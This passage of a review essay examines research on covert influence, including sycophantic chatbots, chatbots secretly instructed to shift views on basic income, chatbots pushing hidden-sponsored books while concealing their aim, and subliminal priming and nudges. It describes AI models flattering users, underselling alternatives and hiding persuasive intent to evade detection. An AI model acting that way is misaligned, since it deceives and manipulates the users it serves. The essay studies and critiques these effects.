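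It is less clear how much of the effect came from flattery and how much from the absence of criticism. An earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues used invented conflicts and compared a flattering reply with one that agreed with the forum that the user was wrong. People who read the critical reply may have become more apologetic than they would have been with no advice.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) therefore compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Among 1,099 participants who each had a single conversation about a conflict, flattery did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so both results could be right, but the comparison suggests that a lack of pushback caused part of the effect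 in the earlier experiments.

The main experiment lasted three weeks and followed 1,364 people, some of whom had no chatbot. The others had 12 conversations with one about personal matters where they were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering version than with the neutral one. People with the flattering version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with others.

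Both differences are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. The change in where people wanted to go for advice is still notable because it is a measured shift in preference that appeared early and persisted through three weeks of use. The experiment can't show what happens over a year.

In a separate test, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say that it understood them best than that it gave the most useful advice. Letting people choose their chatbot's style would not remove the problem if most of them choose the flattering one.

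### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all the political experiments so far, the researchers chose the conversation topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when users choose the topics in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could bring over their preferences from their usual chatbot. They spent four weeks getting used to the new one, and their trust in it rose a little.

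In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In one group, of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot argued directly against their view.

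Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences on basic income, at most once per conversation, if the user touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or poverty. If no natural opening came up, it was not to mention the subject. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into many everyday conversations. Every participant received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

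After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The single direct conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a five-point scale, these shifts are 0.05 and 0.49 points.

The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. Direct persuasion would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and covert persuasion by 1. The margin of error for the covert effect runs from 1.6 points against the intended direction to 3.7 points toward it, so covert persuasion could have no effect on the vote or enough to decide a close referendum.

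### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot rarely had a chance to change opinions on basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4 per cent of the treated group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. This nearly doubled the share, but 40 per cent of the treated group never saw the subject mentioned.

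A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Being in the treated group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who had such a conversation because of it, the effect on them was:

effect on people reached = average effect ÷ increase in the share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

So low exposure accounts for a factor of two, and the direct conversation was still about five times as effective. This is probably partly because the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 212 words in the direct conversation, compared with 54 in a covert one. Repetition didn't make up for the difference. The chatbot had more than twice as many persuasive conversations with the third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings as with the third expected to offer the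 fewest, but it didn't shift their opinions any further.

The timing of the survey also favours the direct conversation, because people answered the questions immediately after it, whereas some had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to argue covertly in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. This comparison is only suggestive, since people who talk about the economy on a given day may differ from those who don't. If the direct effect faded as quickly as the effect in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.14 of the 0.36 would remain after a month. The direct effect would then be about four times as large as the covert effect, instead of ten times. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

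In a test beforehand, both models that the service used, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed people's views of basic income by more than half a standard deviation in one direct conversation, so the problem was not a weak model.

### Whether users sensed the persuasion

The hidden instruction gave the chatbot an undisclosed aim, but some users seem to have noticed signs of it. On a five-point scale, the treated group agreed more strongly than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). A shift of 0.13 would result if about one person in eight moved up one step. After the direct conversation, the difference in how strongly users felt the chatbot was trying to persuade them was about 12 times as large, measured in standard deviations.

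Treated users were also slightly less willing to recommend the service (by 0.13 points) or keep using it (by 0.14 points). They trusted it as much as the control group did. They also sent about as many messages, but the weekly payment gave them a reason to continue, so the differences in willingness are a better guide to what customers might do. Those differences are small and only just statistically significant.

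Velez and colleagues argue that this limits covert persuasion, since a company that pushed harder would be easier to detect and would lose users. That is plausible for a company with strong competitors, but the evidence that covert persuasion would hurt a company's business is thin. Participants were told when they signed up that they might see persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than ordinary customers. Most had also used the service for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, so they would have lost little by leaving.

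### Directed tasks and ordinary use

A pilot by the same researchers helps to separate the effect of secrecy from that of the lack of openings. In July 2026, before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A hidden instruction told it to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, while the other half received a balanced account.

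| What the chatbot did | Who brought up the topic | When people gave their views | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly for social media | The researchers, through a paid task | In the week of the task | 0.17 |
| Argued covertly for social media | The researchers, through a paid task | Three weeks later | 0.10 |
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | The users, if they wished | At the end of the eight weeks | 0.034 |
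| Argued directly about basic income once | The researchers, in a survey | Immediately | 0.36 |

Covert persuasion about social media worked fairly well once people were discussing the subject. Some of the effect was still detectable several weeks later, but by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers had removed the instruction, it had faded to 0.03 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. So persuasion becomes weak when the chatbot has to wait for a subject that users seldom raise and can then say only a sentence or two, not merely because its aim is secret.

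The main experiment is the best evidence so far on covert political persuasion in everyday use, but it tested only one policy and one fixed instruction. The chatbot did not learn which arguments worked, so this was not the closed loop that Chollet described. A company could train its chatbot with Hackenburg and colleagues' method, which would probably make each mention more effective. But the training would be harder than it is for a video platform, because the company would seldom find out whether a user had changed her mind about basic income. Training also wouldn't make users talk about politics more often. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

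Chatbots have far fewer openings to influence people's political opinions than their other decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot which fitness tracker to buy has raised the subject herself, wants a recommendation and may act on it within minutes. A person who asks for advice about a quarrel gives a flattering chatbot an opening to influence them in the first message. Velez and colleagues tested neither situation, so their small effect is no reason to dismiss the much larger effects that Sabour and colleagues found in imaginary purchases. Measuring how much those effects would shrink in real purchases requires the same kind of experiment, with customers who bring their own questions and spend their own money.

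## What psychology knows about influence outside awareness

Some people who used Velez and colleagues' chatbot sensed that it was meant to persuade them, although nobody had told them so. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were arguing about how much influence escapes people's notice. Many of their best-known results failed to replicate, and a market researcher had made up the most famous one.

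### Messages too fast to see

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary told a press conference that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, for three milliseconds at a time, every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. He claimed that popcorn sales rose by 58 per cent and soda sales by 18 per cent. In Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, the psychologist Wolfgang Stroebe recounts that Britain and Australia banned the technique, that researchers could not reproduce the result, and that Vicary admitted five years later that it was "a gimmick". *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* (2015) reports a pooled correlation of about 0.06 for subliminal persuasion across studies, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in what people choose.

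In the 1980s, companies sold self-help cassettes with messages supposedly hidden in the recording. Anthony Greenwald and co-authors gave 237 people tapes meant to improve either memory or self-confidence, and secretly put the wrong label on half of them. After five weeks of daily listening, the tapes had improved neither. But people believed they had improved in whichever of the two the label named, even when the label was wrong.

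Stroebe and his colleagues had more success with a brand of iced tea. During a computer task they flashed "Lipton Ice" for 23 milliseconds at a time, then offered people the tea or mineral water. In one experiment they first gave half the volunteers salty drops. Among thirsty people, more than 80 per cent chose the tea after the flashes and 30 per cent without them. Among those who weren't thirsty, about half chose it after the flashes and 20 per cent without them, although Stroebe writes that the flashes work only on thirsty people. The 30-point gap among people who weren't thirsty may be due to chance, but so may part of the larger gap among thirsty people.

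A later experiment found the effect only in thirsty people who liked the tea but didn't drink it regularly. The effects also seem to be brief. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* (2013) reports "long-term" (over five seconds) effects of logos that people had not consciously seen.

Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, tested how complicated a decision can be and still be informed by an unseen word. Forty people read sentences such as "Edward is clever" or "Edward is stupid". The last word appeared for about 32 milliseconds between strings of random letters. They then said whether a friend should hire Edward. They got 58 per cent of these decisions right, whereas guessing would get 50 per cent right.

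The score fell to 54 per cent when participants had to compare the hidden word with something they had just read, such as that Mary wanted to hire a physicist. It fell to 52 per cent, which is not reliably better than guessing, when they also had to work out that a physicist has a science degree. When the last word was visible, they were right 94 per cent of the time. An advertiser who is free to show a message openly would gain very little by hiding it.

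### Pictures altered to fool a machine

Engineers can make image-recognition software mistake a vase for a cat by changing the picture so slightly that people hardly notice. They calculate which small change to each pixel pushes the software furthest towards "cat". In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and co-authors reported in *Nature Communications* that these changes also affect people slightly.

In one study, people saw two copies of a picture, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards something else, and had to choose which looked more like a cat. Neither looked like a cat, but people picked the "cat" copy more often than chance, even when the alterations changed no pixel's value by more than two steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

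The researchers calculated the changes using artificial neural networks, without measuring how people responded to each change, so changes tuned to human responses might work better. But the experiment made people choose between two nearly identical pictures, so even a slight difference could determine their choice. Someone deciding whether to buy a coat also considers the price and the weather.

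### Words that were supposed to slow people down

In behavioural priming, people see the stimulus but supposedly don't notice its effect. John Bargh and co-authors reported in 1996 that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age. They tested 30 students in each of two experiments. Stéphane Doyen and co-authors repeated the test with 120 people in 2012, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, they found slowing only when the experimenters expected it. FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, a catalogue of repeated studies, lists the finding as "reversed".

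*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues) collected 70 close replications of 49 social priming findings. The effect was smaller than the original in 94 per cent of the replications, and only 17 per cent found a significant effect in the original direction. Twelve of the 18 replications that involved an original author succeeded, while none of the other 52 did.

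When only the researchers who discovered an effect can reproduce it, they may know details that make it appear, or they may unintentionally run and analyse their studies in a way that favours it. Either way, the effect is useless to anyone else, including a company that wants to steer strangers.

Averaging the published studies hid how unreliable their results were. A 2016 review of 133 priming studies found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. According to Replication Index, a blog critical of this research, a later reanalysis of the same literature estimated that only about 12 per cent of the statistically significant results would replicate.

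### The reasons people give

The classic work on unrecognised influence is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and when asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons, much as an onlooker would, from general ideas about why anyone would act that way.

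In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and co-authors described an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. Some of those who missed a swap justified their choice with features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

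A preference between two strangers' faces matters little, so people may not have cared enough to notice. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and co-authors ran a test with political opinions. They secretly reversed some of people's survey answers, then asked them to confirm the answers. People corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further if the researchers had also asked them to argue for those answers. People produced much of this shift themselves, by finding reasons for a view they had not held. None of the experiments with flashed words produced a lasting shift in preferences.

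### The sceptical case

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reviewed this field and found little convincing evidence of such influences. Newell and Shanks think the experimenters in the stockings study asked the wrong question. If shoppers examine the pairs from left to right and switch to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last, they will end up choosing the one on the far right when all the pairs are identical. They would be judging quality throughout, so they would be right to cite quality and deny that position was their reason. Similarly, Newell and Shanks argue, if someone viewed a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and took the last one, nobody would say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced her.

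Another well-known result comes from a gambling game in which people draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that people began to avoid the bad decks before they knew which ones were bad. The researchers asked them open questions such as "tell me all you know about what is going on in this game". On average, people showed no sign of a hunch until about the 50th card.

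Tiago Maia and James McClelland ran the game again in 2004, but asked people to rate each deck and say which they would choose if they could keep only one. At the first check, after 20 cards, 85 per cent named a good deck. The players knew at least as much as their choices showed, which the earlier, vaguer questions had not revealed.

People also know more about their own habits than they can put into words. Researchers asked family doctors to make prescribing decisions about 130 imaginary patients, and calculated from their decisions how much weight each doctor gave to facts such as age and cholesterol. Ten months later, the doctors looked at charts of 12 doctors' weightings and picked the three most like their own. They included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

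Holland, Veling and other researchers in the field (2014) replied that the sceptical review rests on a biased selection of studies. Yeates and co-authors (2014) agreed that nobody had established an "intelligent" unconscious that makes complex decisions, but warned against concluding that there are no unconscious influences.

Even if Newell and Shanks are entirely right, people can still be steered without knowing it. In one of their examples, a mother tells her child that spinach is rich in iron, and years later the child, now an adult, orders spinach because it is healthy. The adult may have forgotten the mother's advice, but Newell and Shanks don't call the choice unconscious, because the adult is aware of the belief behind it. By the same reasoning, people in the button task chose consciously, although they didn't know that a program was hiding rewards from them. This scepticism therefore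 counts against unrecognised influence but has little bearing on undisclosed aims.

### What a sound test of awareness requires

Newell and Shanks set four requirements for a test of awareness. It should ask only about what drives the behaviour, and the question about the stockings' position probably did not do this. Researchers should ask during the task or straight afterwards, before people forget. They should make the answer as easy as possible to recall, for example by showing the same cues again. The result should not depend on irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to please the experimenter.

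A supermarket experiment that Stroebe describes shows why these rules matter. Shoppers bought more French wine when French accordion music was playing and more German wine when brass band music was playing. When interviewed later, very few could say whether they had heard any music. The music may have influenced them without their noticing, or they may have noticed it and soon forgotten.

A further problem with tests of unseen stimuli is that researchers have to show that people saw nothing. In 2007 Ran Hassin and co-authors reported that flashing the Israeli flag for 16 milliseconds changed people's political answers and how they later voted. When asked to tell the hidden flag from a scrambled one, participants did no better than chance. Newell and Shanks object that people give up on a task that feels impossible. In another experiment using this kind of test, people identified more of the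 hard images when researchers mixed in some easy ones to keep them trying.

Awareness tests with few participants can also miss slight awareness. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025), in *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*, pooled 16 experiments in which a briefly flashed word was meant to affect how people processed the next word's grammar. In nine of the experiments, the awareness test had found no significant difference from guessing. Together, they showed that people could identify the relevant feature of the hidden words slightly better than chance, equivalent to about 52 right answers in 100. An experiment needed at least 49 people to have a good chance of detecting this, but the largest had 39.

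Researchers sometimes drop everyone who passes the awareness test and analyse the rest. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) explains how this can make an effect look unconscious when it isn't. Suppose 100 people all see the hidden words well enough to get 60 per cent right in the long run, and each answers 20 questions. About 24 of them will score ten or less by bad luck. The researcher will classify those 24 as unaware, although they see as well as the other 76, and any effect the words have on them will look unconscious.

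Schmidt and a co-author (2024) want researchers to stop selecting people in this way. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), written by 32 researchers with differing views, would allow it if researchers can show that such errors don't explain their result. It also recommends both asking people what they experienced and testing what they can identify, after every trial if possible.

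Strict tests of awareness can miss real unconscious effects. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* (2024) argues that researchers who insist on chance-level scores have to make the stimulus so faint that it may have no effect at all. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (2026) was more careful than most studies. The researchers trained six people thoroughly in the awareness task and tested each of them with hidden arrows over many sessions. Three of the six showed results consistent with unconscious priming. The effect may well exist, but it concerns how quickly people recognise an arrow, which is very different from deciding how to vote.

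### Nudges that people know about

A nudge often has an undisclosed aim, and researchers can test whether the secrecy matters by disclosing the aim. In 2015 George Loewenstein and co-authors asked people to fill in a form about the care they would want at the end of life. One option, either prolonging life or keeping the patient comfortable, was already selected, and people tended to keep it. Telling them about the preselection did not significantly weaken its effect. Hendrik Bruns and co-authors found much the same in 2018, when they gave people money and suggested a preset donation to climate protection.

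This seems to conflict with Hrnjic and Tomczak's warning that people who know about a nudge can cancel its effect. But a preselected option saves effort, and people may take it as advice, even when everyone knows why it is there. The program in the button task worked only as long as the rewards stayed hidden, so an announcement would probably have ruined it. The nudges in these two experiments also had fairly respectable aims. People might react differently to a note saying that a company had preselected the more expensive insurance to increase its profits.

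### How strong nudges are

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and co-authors combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would do something without a nudge, an effect that size would raise the share to about two-thirds. Maximilian Maier and co-authors replied in the same journal that the average was misleading, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. After they corrected for this, the average fell to 0.04, which would raise the share from 50 to about 52 per cent. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues note that the plausible range for the corrected average is zero to 0.14.

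A correction like this depends on assumptions about unpublished studies. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided most of that difficulty by obtaining every trial run by two large American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government agencies. The average nudge in academic journals had raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small studies, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

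The units' result is more consistent with Maier's estimate than it looks. A rise of 1.4 percentage points from their starting level of about 17.5 per cent is roughly 0.05 standard deviations. The average nudge therefore seems to have a real effect, but only about a tenth as large as Mertens and co-authors reported.

An average can also hide a few strong nudges among many useless ones. Maier and co-authors found that effects varied widely in most areas, and they could not rule out an effect from changing the structure of a choice, for instance by preselecting an option. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues add that giving up on the subject too early could be harmful, because companies can use the same methods against people's interests.

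### Testing many versions

Psychologists usually choose one stimulus in advance and show it to everyone. A learning system can try many and keep the best, so it is not limited to the average effect. Suppose that a company writes 100 versions of a message, and that their true effects vary around an average of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

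effect of the best version ≈ 0.04 + 2.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.17

That is four times the average, though still slightly below what researchers usually call a small effect. To detect an effect of 0.17 reliably, the company would need nearly 600 people for each version and as many again who saw no message, or about 60,000 in all. It would need more to tell the best version from the second best. A large platform can easily run a test that size, but a psychology department can't. The version that scores best in the test will usually do worse afterwards, though, because part of its lead was luck.

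Testing every version on each person is much harder. HeartSteps could send each user at most 210 suggestions in 42 days, so it could have tried each of 100 versions only about twice per person, and the suggestions were losing their effect during that time. A video feed makes far more choices for each viewer and learns faster, but it still has to rely mostly on data from other people.

Tailoring helps only if people differ in what works on them. An unseen stimulus could push some people one way and others the opposite way, so that the average effect is zero but a system could still exploit the effect on each person. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (2025) re-examined 26 null results from eight studies for this pattern and found that such differences were not hiding real effects. This makes personalised subliminal messages unpromising.

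Timing is more promising. Stroebe's flashes worked best on people who were thirsty, had no fixed habit and were about to choose a drink. A shopping app's records may reveal that someone orders a drink most afternoons and keeps changing brands, and the app can show her an ordinary advertisement at three o'clock. She would see it and know what it was for, but not why it appeared at that moment.

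## Whether people notice when an algorithm steers them

People usually know that an advertisement is paid for, but a reader who asks a chatbot for a good thriller may take the answer as honest advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a chatbot can steer such a reader and how often the reader notices.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

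The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books it showed each person as sponsored, so the sponsored books should have been about as good as the rest. Someone immune to promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

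Some people used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The others talked to a chatbot, based on one of five AI models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which searched the catalogue and recommended books. One version of the chatbot only put sponsored books first. Another was told to persuade people to choose them. A third was told the same, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. The last was told to persuade people without letting them notice.

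| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search engine to a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, that share nearly tripled, and the five models were about equally persuasive.

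This experiment is closer to real shopping than the imaginary purchases that Sabour and colleagues studied. But people weren't spending their own money, and most of them didn't value the prize much. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, about two-thirds took the dollar. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. A small push can change a choice that people care so little about, but someone buying a car might be harder to influence.

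The persuading chatbots praised sponsored books almost every time and often explained why one would suit the particular reader. They also undersold the other books with caveats and flat descriptions, which were the best predictors that a reader would choose a sponsored book. These are only correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. Underselling might go unnoticed because readers can discount praise they see, but can't easily tell when praise has been left out.

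### What the detection score measures

After people had chosen, the researchers asked whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. A person's detection score is the share of those books that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. For the persuading chatbot, the average works out like this:

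detection score = share who reported bias × accuracy of those who did = 0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

22.3 per cent of people reported bias, and they were right about four-fifths of the books they named. The score is low mainly because most people reported no bias. With the chatbot that hid its aim, 14.6 per cent reported bias, with 68 per cent accuracy.

Working backwards with the same formula gives an estimate of about 9.6 per cent for the share of people who reported bias when the chatbot only put sponsored books first. They were right about little more than a third of the books they named, so many of them were probably guessing.

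### What hiding costs

That figure can be used to estimate how much influence the chatbot lost by concealing its persuasion. The first line below shows the increase in sponsored choices over the non-persuading chatbot, and the second shows the increase in reports of bias. All figures are in percentage points.

extra sponsored choices: 61.2 − 26.8 = 34.4 without hiding, 40.7 − 26.8 = 13.9 with hiding

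extra reports of bias: 22.3 − 9.6 = 12.7 without hiding, 14.6 − 9.6 = 5.0 with hiding

The chatbot's influence and the rate at which people noticed it steering them both fell by about 60 per cent. The comparison is rough, partly because Salvi and colleagues tested the covert version two weeks after the other two, on newly recruited people. But the result fits the eight-week experiment on basic income, in which covert persuasion was weak and hard to notice.

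The chatbots hid their aim largely by promoting the sponsored books less. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others when they had no instructions to hide their aim, but only 29 more when they did. With those instructions, they also mostly stopped giving the other books flat descriptions. Differences like these statistically account for more than 90 per cent of the gap in how often people chose sponsored books.

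This trade-off may not be fixed. The chatbots had to guess which tactics people would notice, and nobody has tested those guesses. If praise was what people noticed, dropping the flat descriptions may not have made the chatbots' steering any harder to detect. A company with records of both sales and complaints could train a chatbot to find tactics that sell well and attract few complaints.

### Labels and second thoughts

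The warning and labels disclosed that the chatbots were promoting some books. They reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. But readers couldn't learn from a label what they would have thought of the other books if the chatbots had described them fairly. The chatbots also sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

Before people learned the truth, between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no reliable difference between groups. The sponsored books were no worse than the others, so people who had been talked into one had little reason to give it up. Salvi and colleagues therefore read too much into the result when they take it as a sign that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction.

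The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about five points in the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the chatbot that only put sponsored books first, and by 1.2 points with the search engine. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so a five-point fall means roughly one in seven of them gave it up. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels. Perhaps they learned something new from the full explanation, or perhaps they disliked finding out that they had been in an experiment on manipulation.

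People could exchange the book only for a dollar, not for another book, so the experiment can't show how many would have chosen differently if they had known about the sponsorship.

### The search engine experiments

The idea that people can't tell when software is steering them became widely known through experiments on search rankings. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more. Participants researched election candidates for up to 15 minutes on an imitation of Google. All of them could open the same 30 web pages, but the order favoured one candidate or another. The first participants were Americans judging two Australian politicians they barely knew, and the last were 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 election.

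Epstein (2023), in *America's Digital Shield*, told a US Senate committee that 99.5 per cent of the Indian participants showed no awareness of the bias in the search rankings. He thinks people trust the top results because most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer usually comes first. When he put the answers to simple questions in random positions, biased political rankings influenced people less.

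The computer scientist Katharina Zweig accepts that rankings influence voters but argues that the headline figures are badly inflated. Zweig's *Watching the watchers* describes an early experiment in which 34 people saw results that favoured candidate A, whose supporters in that group rose from 8 to 22. Another 34 saw results that favoured candidate B, whose supporters rose from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson divided the 15 new supporters by the 31 original ones and got 48 per cent. But the 15 were only 22 per cent of the 68 people in the two groups, and 14 of them were in the first group.

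In India, the favoured candidates gained between 2 and 4 per cent of voters. Epstein and Robertson's own measure gives 10.6 per cent, and they reached about 20 per cent only by leaving out people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. Epstein has also said that up to 80 per cent of some demographic groups can be shifted, but that figure comes from searching through many subgroups, some of which will show extreme results by chance. Zweig acknowledges that an effect of 2 to 4 per cent could still decide a close election.

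The figure for awareness has problems too. Epstein and Robertson counted people as aware only if they ticked a box saying that something about the rankings had bothered them and then wrote a comment suggesting bias. Anyone who noticed the slant but didn't mind it would have counted as unaware. Later work by Epstein's group again found low rates. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 experiment in which people used three biased platforms, reports that 5.48 per cent showed awareness.

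Epstein adds that the few people who notice the bias shift even further in its direction. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024) reports this for the 8.6 per cent who noticed it in a large American experiment. But people who read the top results closely are probably the most likely both to notice the bias and to be persuaded by it. If so, noticing the bias did not itself make them easier to steer. In India, the 0.5 per cent who noticed were about 11 people, too few to draw a conclusion from.

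### Writing with a biased assistant

Unlike a search engine, a writing assistant suggests words that people may adopt as their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media with some people and against it with others.

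In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and by 0.19 in the other direction with the critical one.

Only 10 per cent of people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. These figures concern an undisclosed aim, since people could read every suggestion but not the instructions behind it. The researchers also asked people whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, a question that concerns unrecognised influence. About 34 per cent of those who agreed with the assistant said yes, as did about 20 per cent of those who disagreed.

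The survey answers are weak evidence for Jakesch and colleagues' conclusion that people were often unaware of the assistant's influence. The favourable assistant produced a ten-point rise in the share of people who said social media was good. It may have shifted other people's views slightly, but many of those who said it hadn't changed their thinking could have been right.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published two follow-up experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the first involved 1,485 people who wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. People who only read a list of the assistant's arguments shifted less. The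 roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions still moved towards its view.

Most people again called the assistant balanced and said it had not influenced them. More of them were probably mistaken this time, because an average shift of half a point means that half the people moved a full point, or that fewer people moved further.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks in advance and then wrote about a subject such as fracking or the death penalty. The researchers told some people before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others right after. Neither step reduced the shift in opinion. Someone who has just written an argument for fracking still has that argument in mind, even if they know the assistant was biased.

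Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. The experiments can't separate these explanations. *Reactive Writers* (2026) also notes that researchers don't understand in detail how an assistant's ideas enter a person's writing. The result resembles Strandberg's experiment with reversed survey answers, in which people moved further towards a false answer if they had argued for it. Mor Naaman, a co-author of both writing studies, calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

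### Advice that people discount, and advice they recognise

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal et al., 2026) compared the information people found helpful with the information that changed their judgement. The researchers asked 278 Americans to rate four products, including a camera and a dog lead, that a friend wanted them to buy. People rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and again after reading whichever they hadn't yet seen. The summaries and reviews were either clearly positive or clearly negative.

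In a study by Wang and colleagues, people ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 per cent.

People may have been influenced without noticing, but a source can be helpful without changing a rating. If the summary and the reviews agree, whichever people read first will move the rating, and the second will add little. The summaries did have much more influence when people read them first.

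The researchers had not planned this comparison, and their numbers are not quite consistent. They report that in about 28 per cent of cases people ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more. They give the same figure for all the cases in which the summary had more influence. If both figures were right, nobody would have recognised when the summary influenced them more, which is hard to believe. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain.

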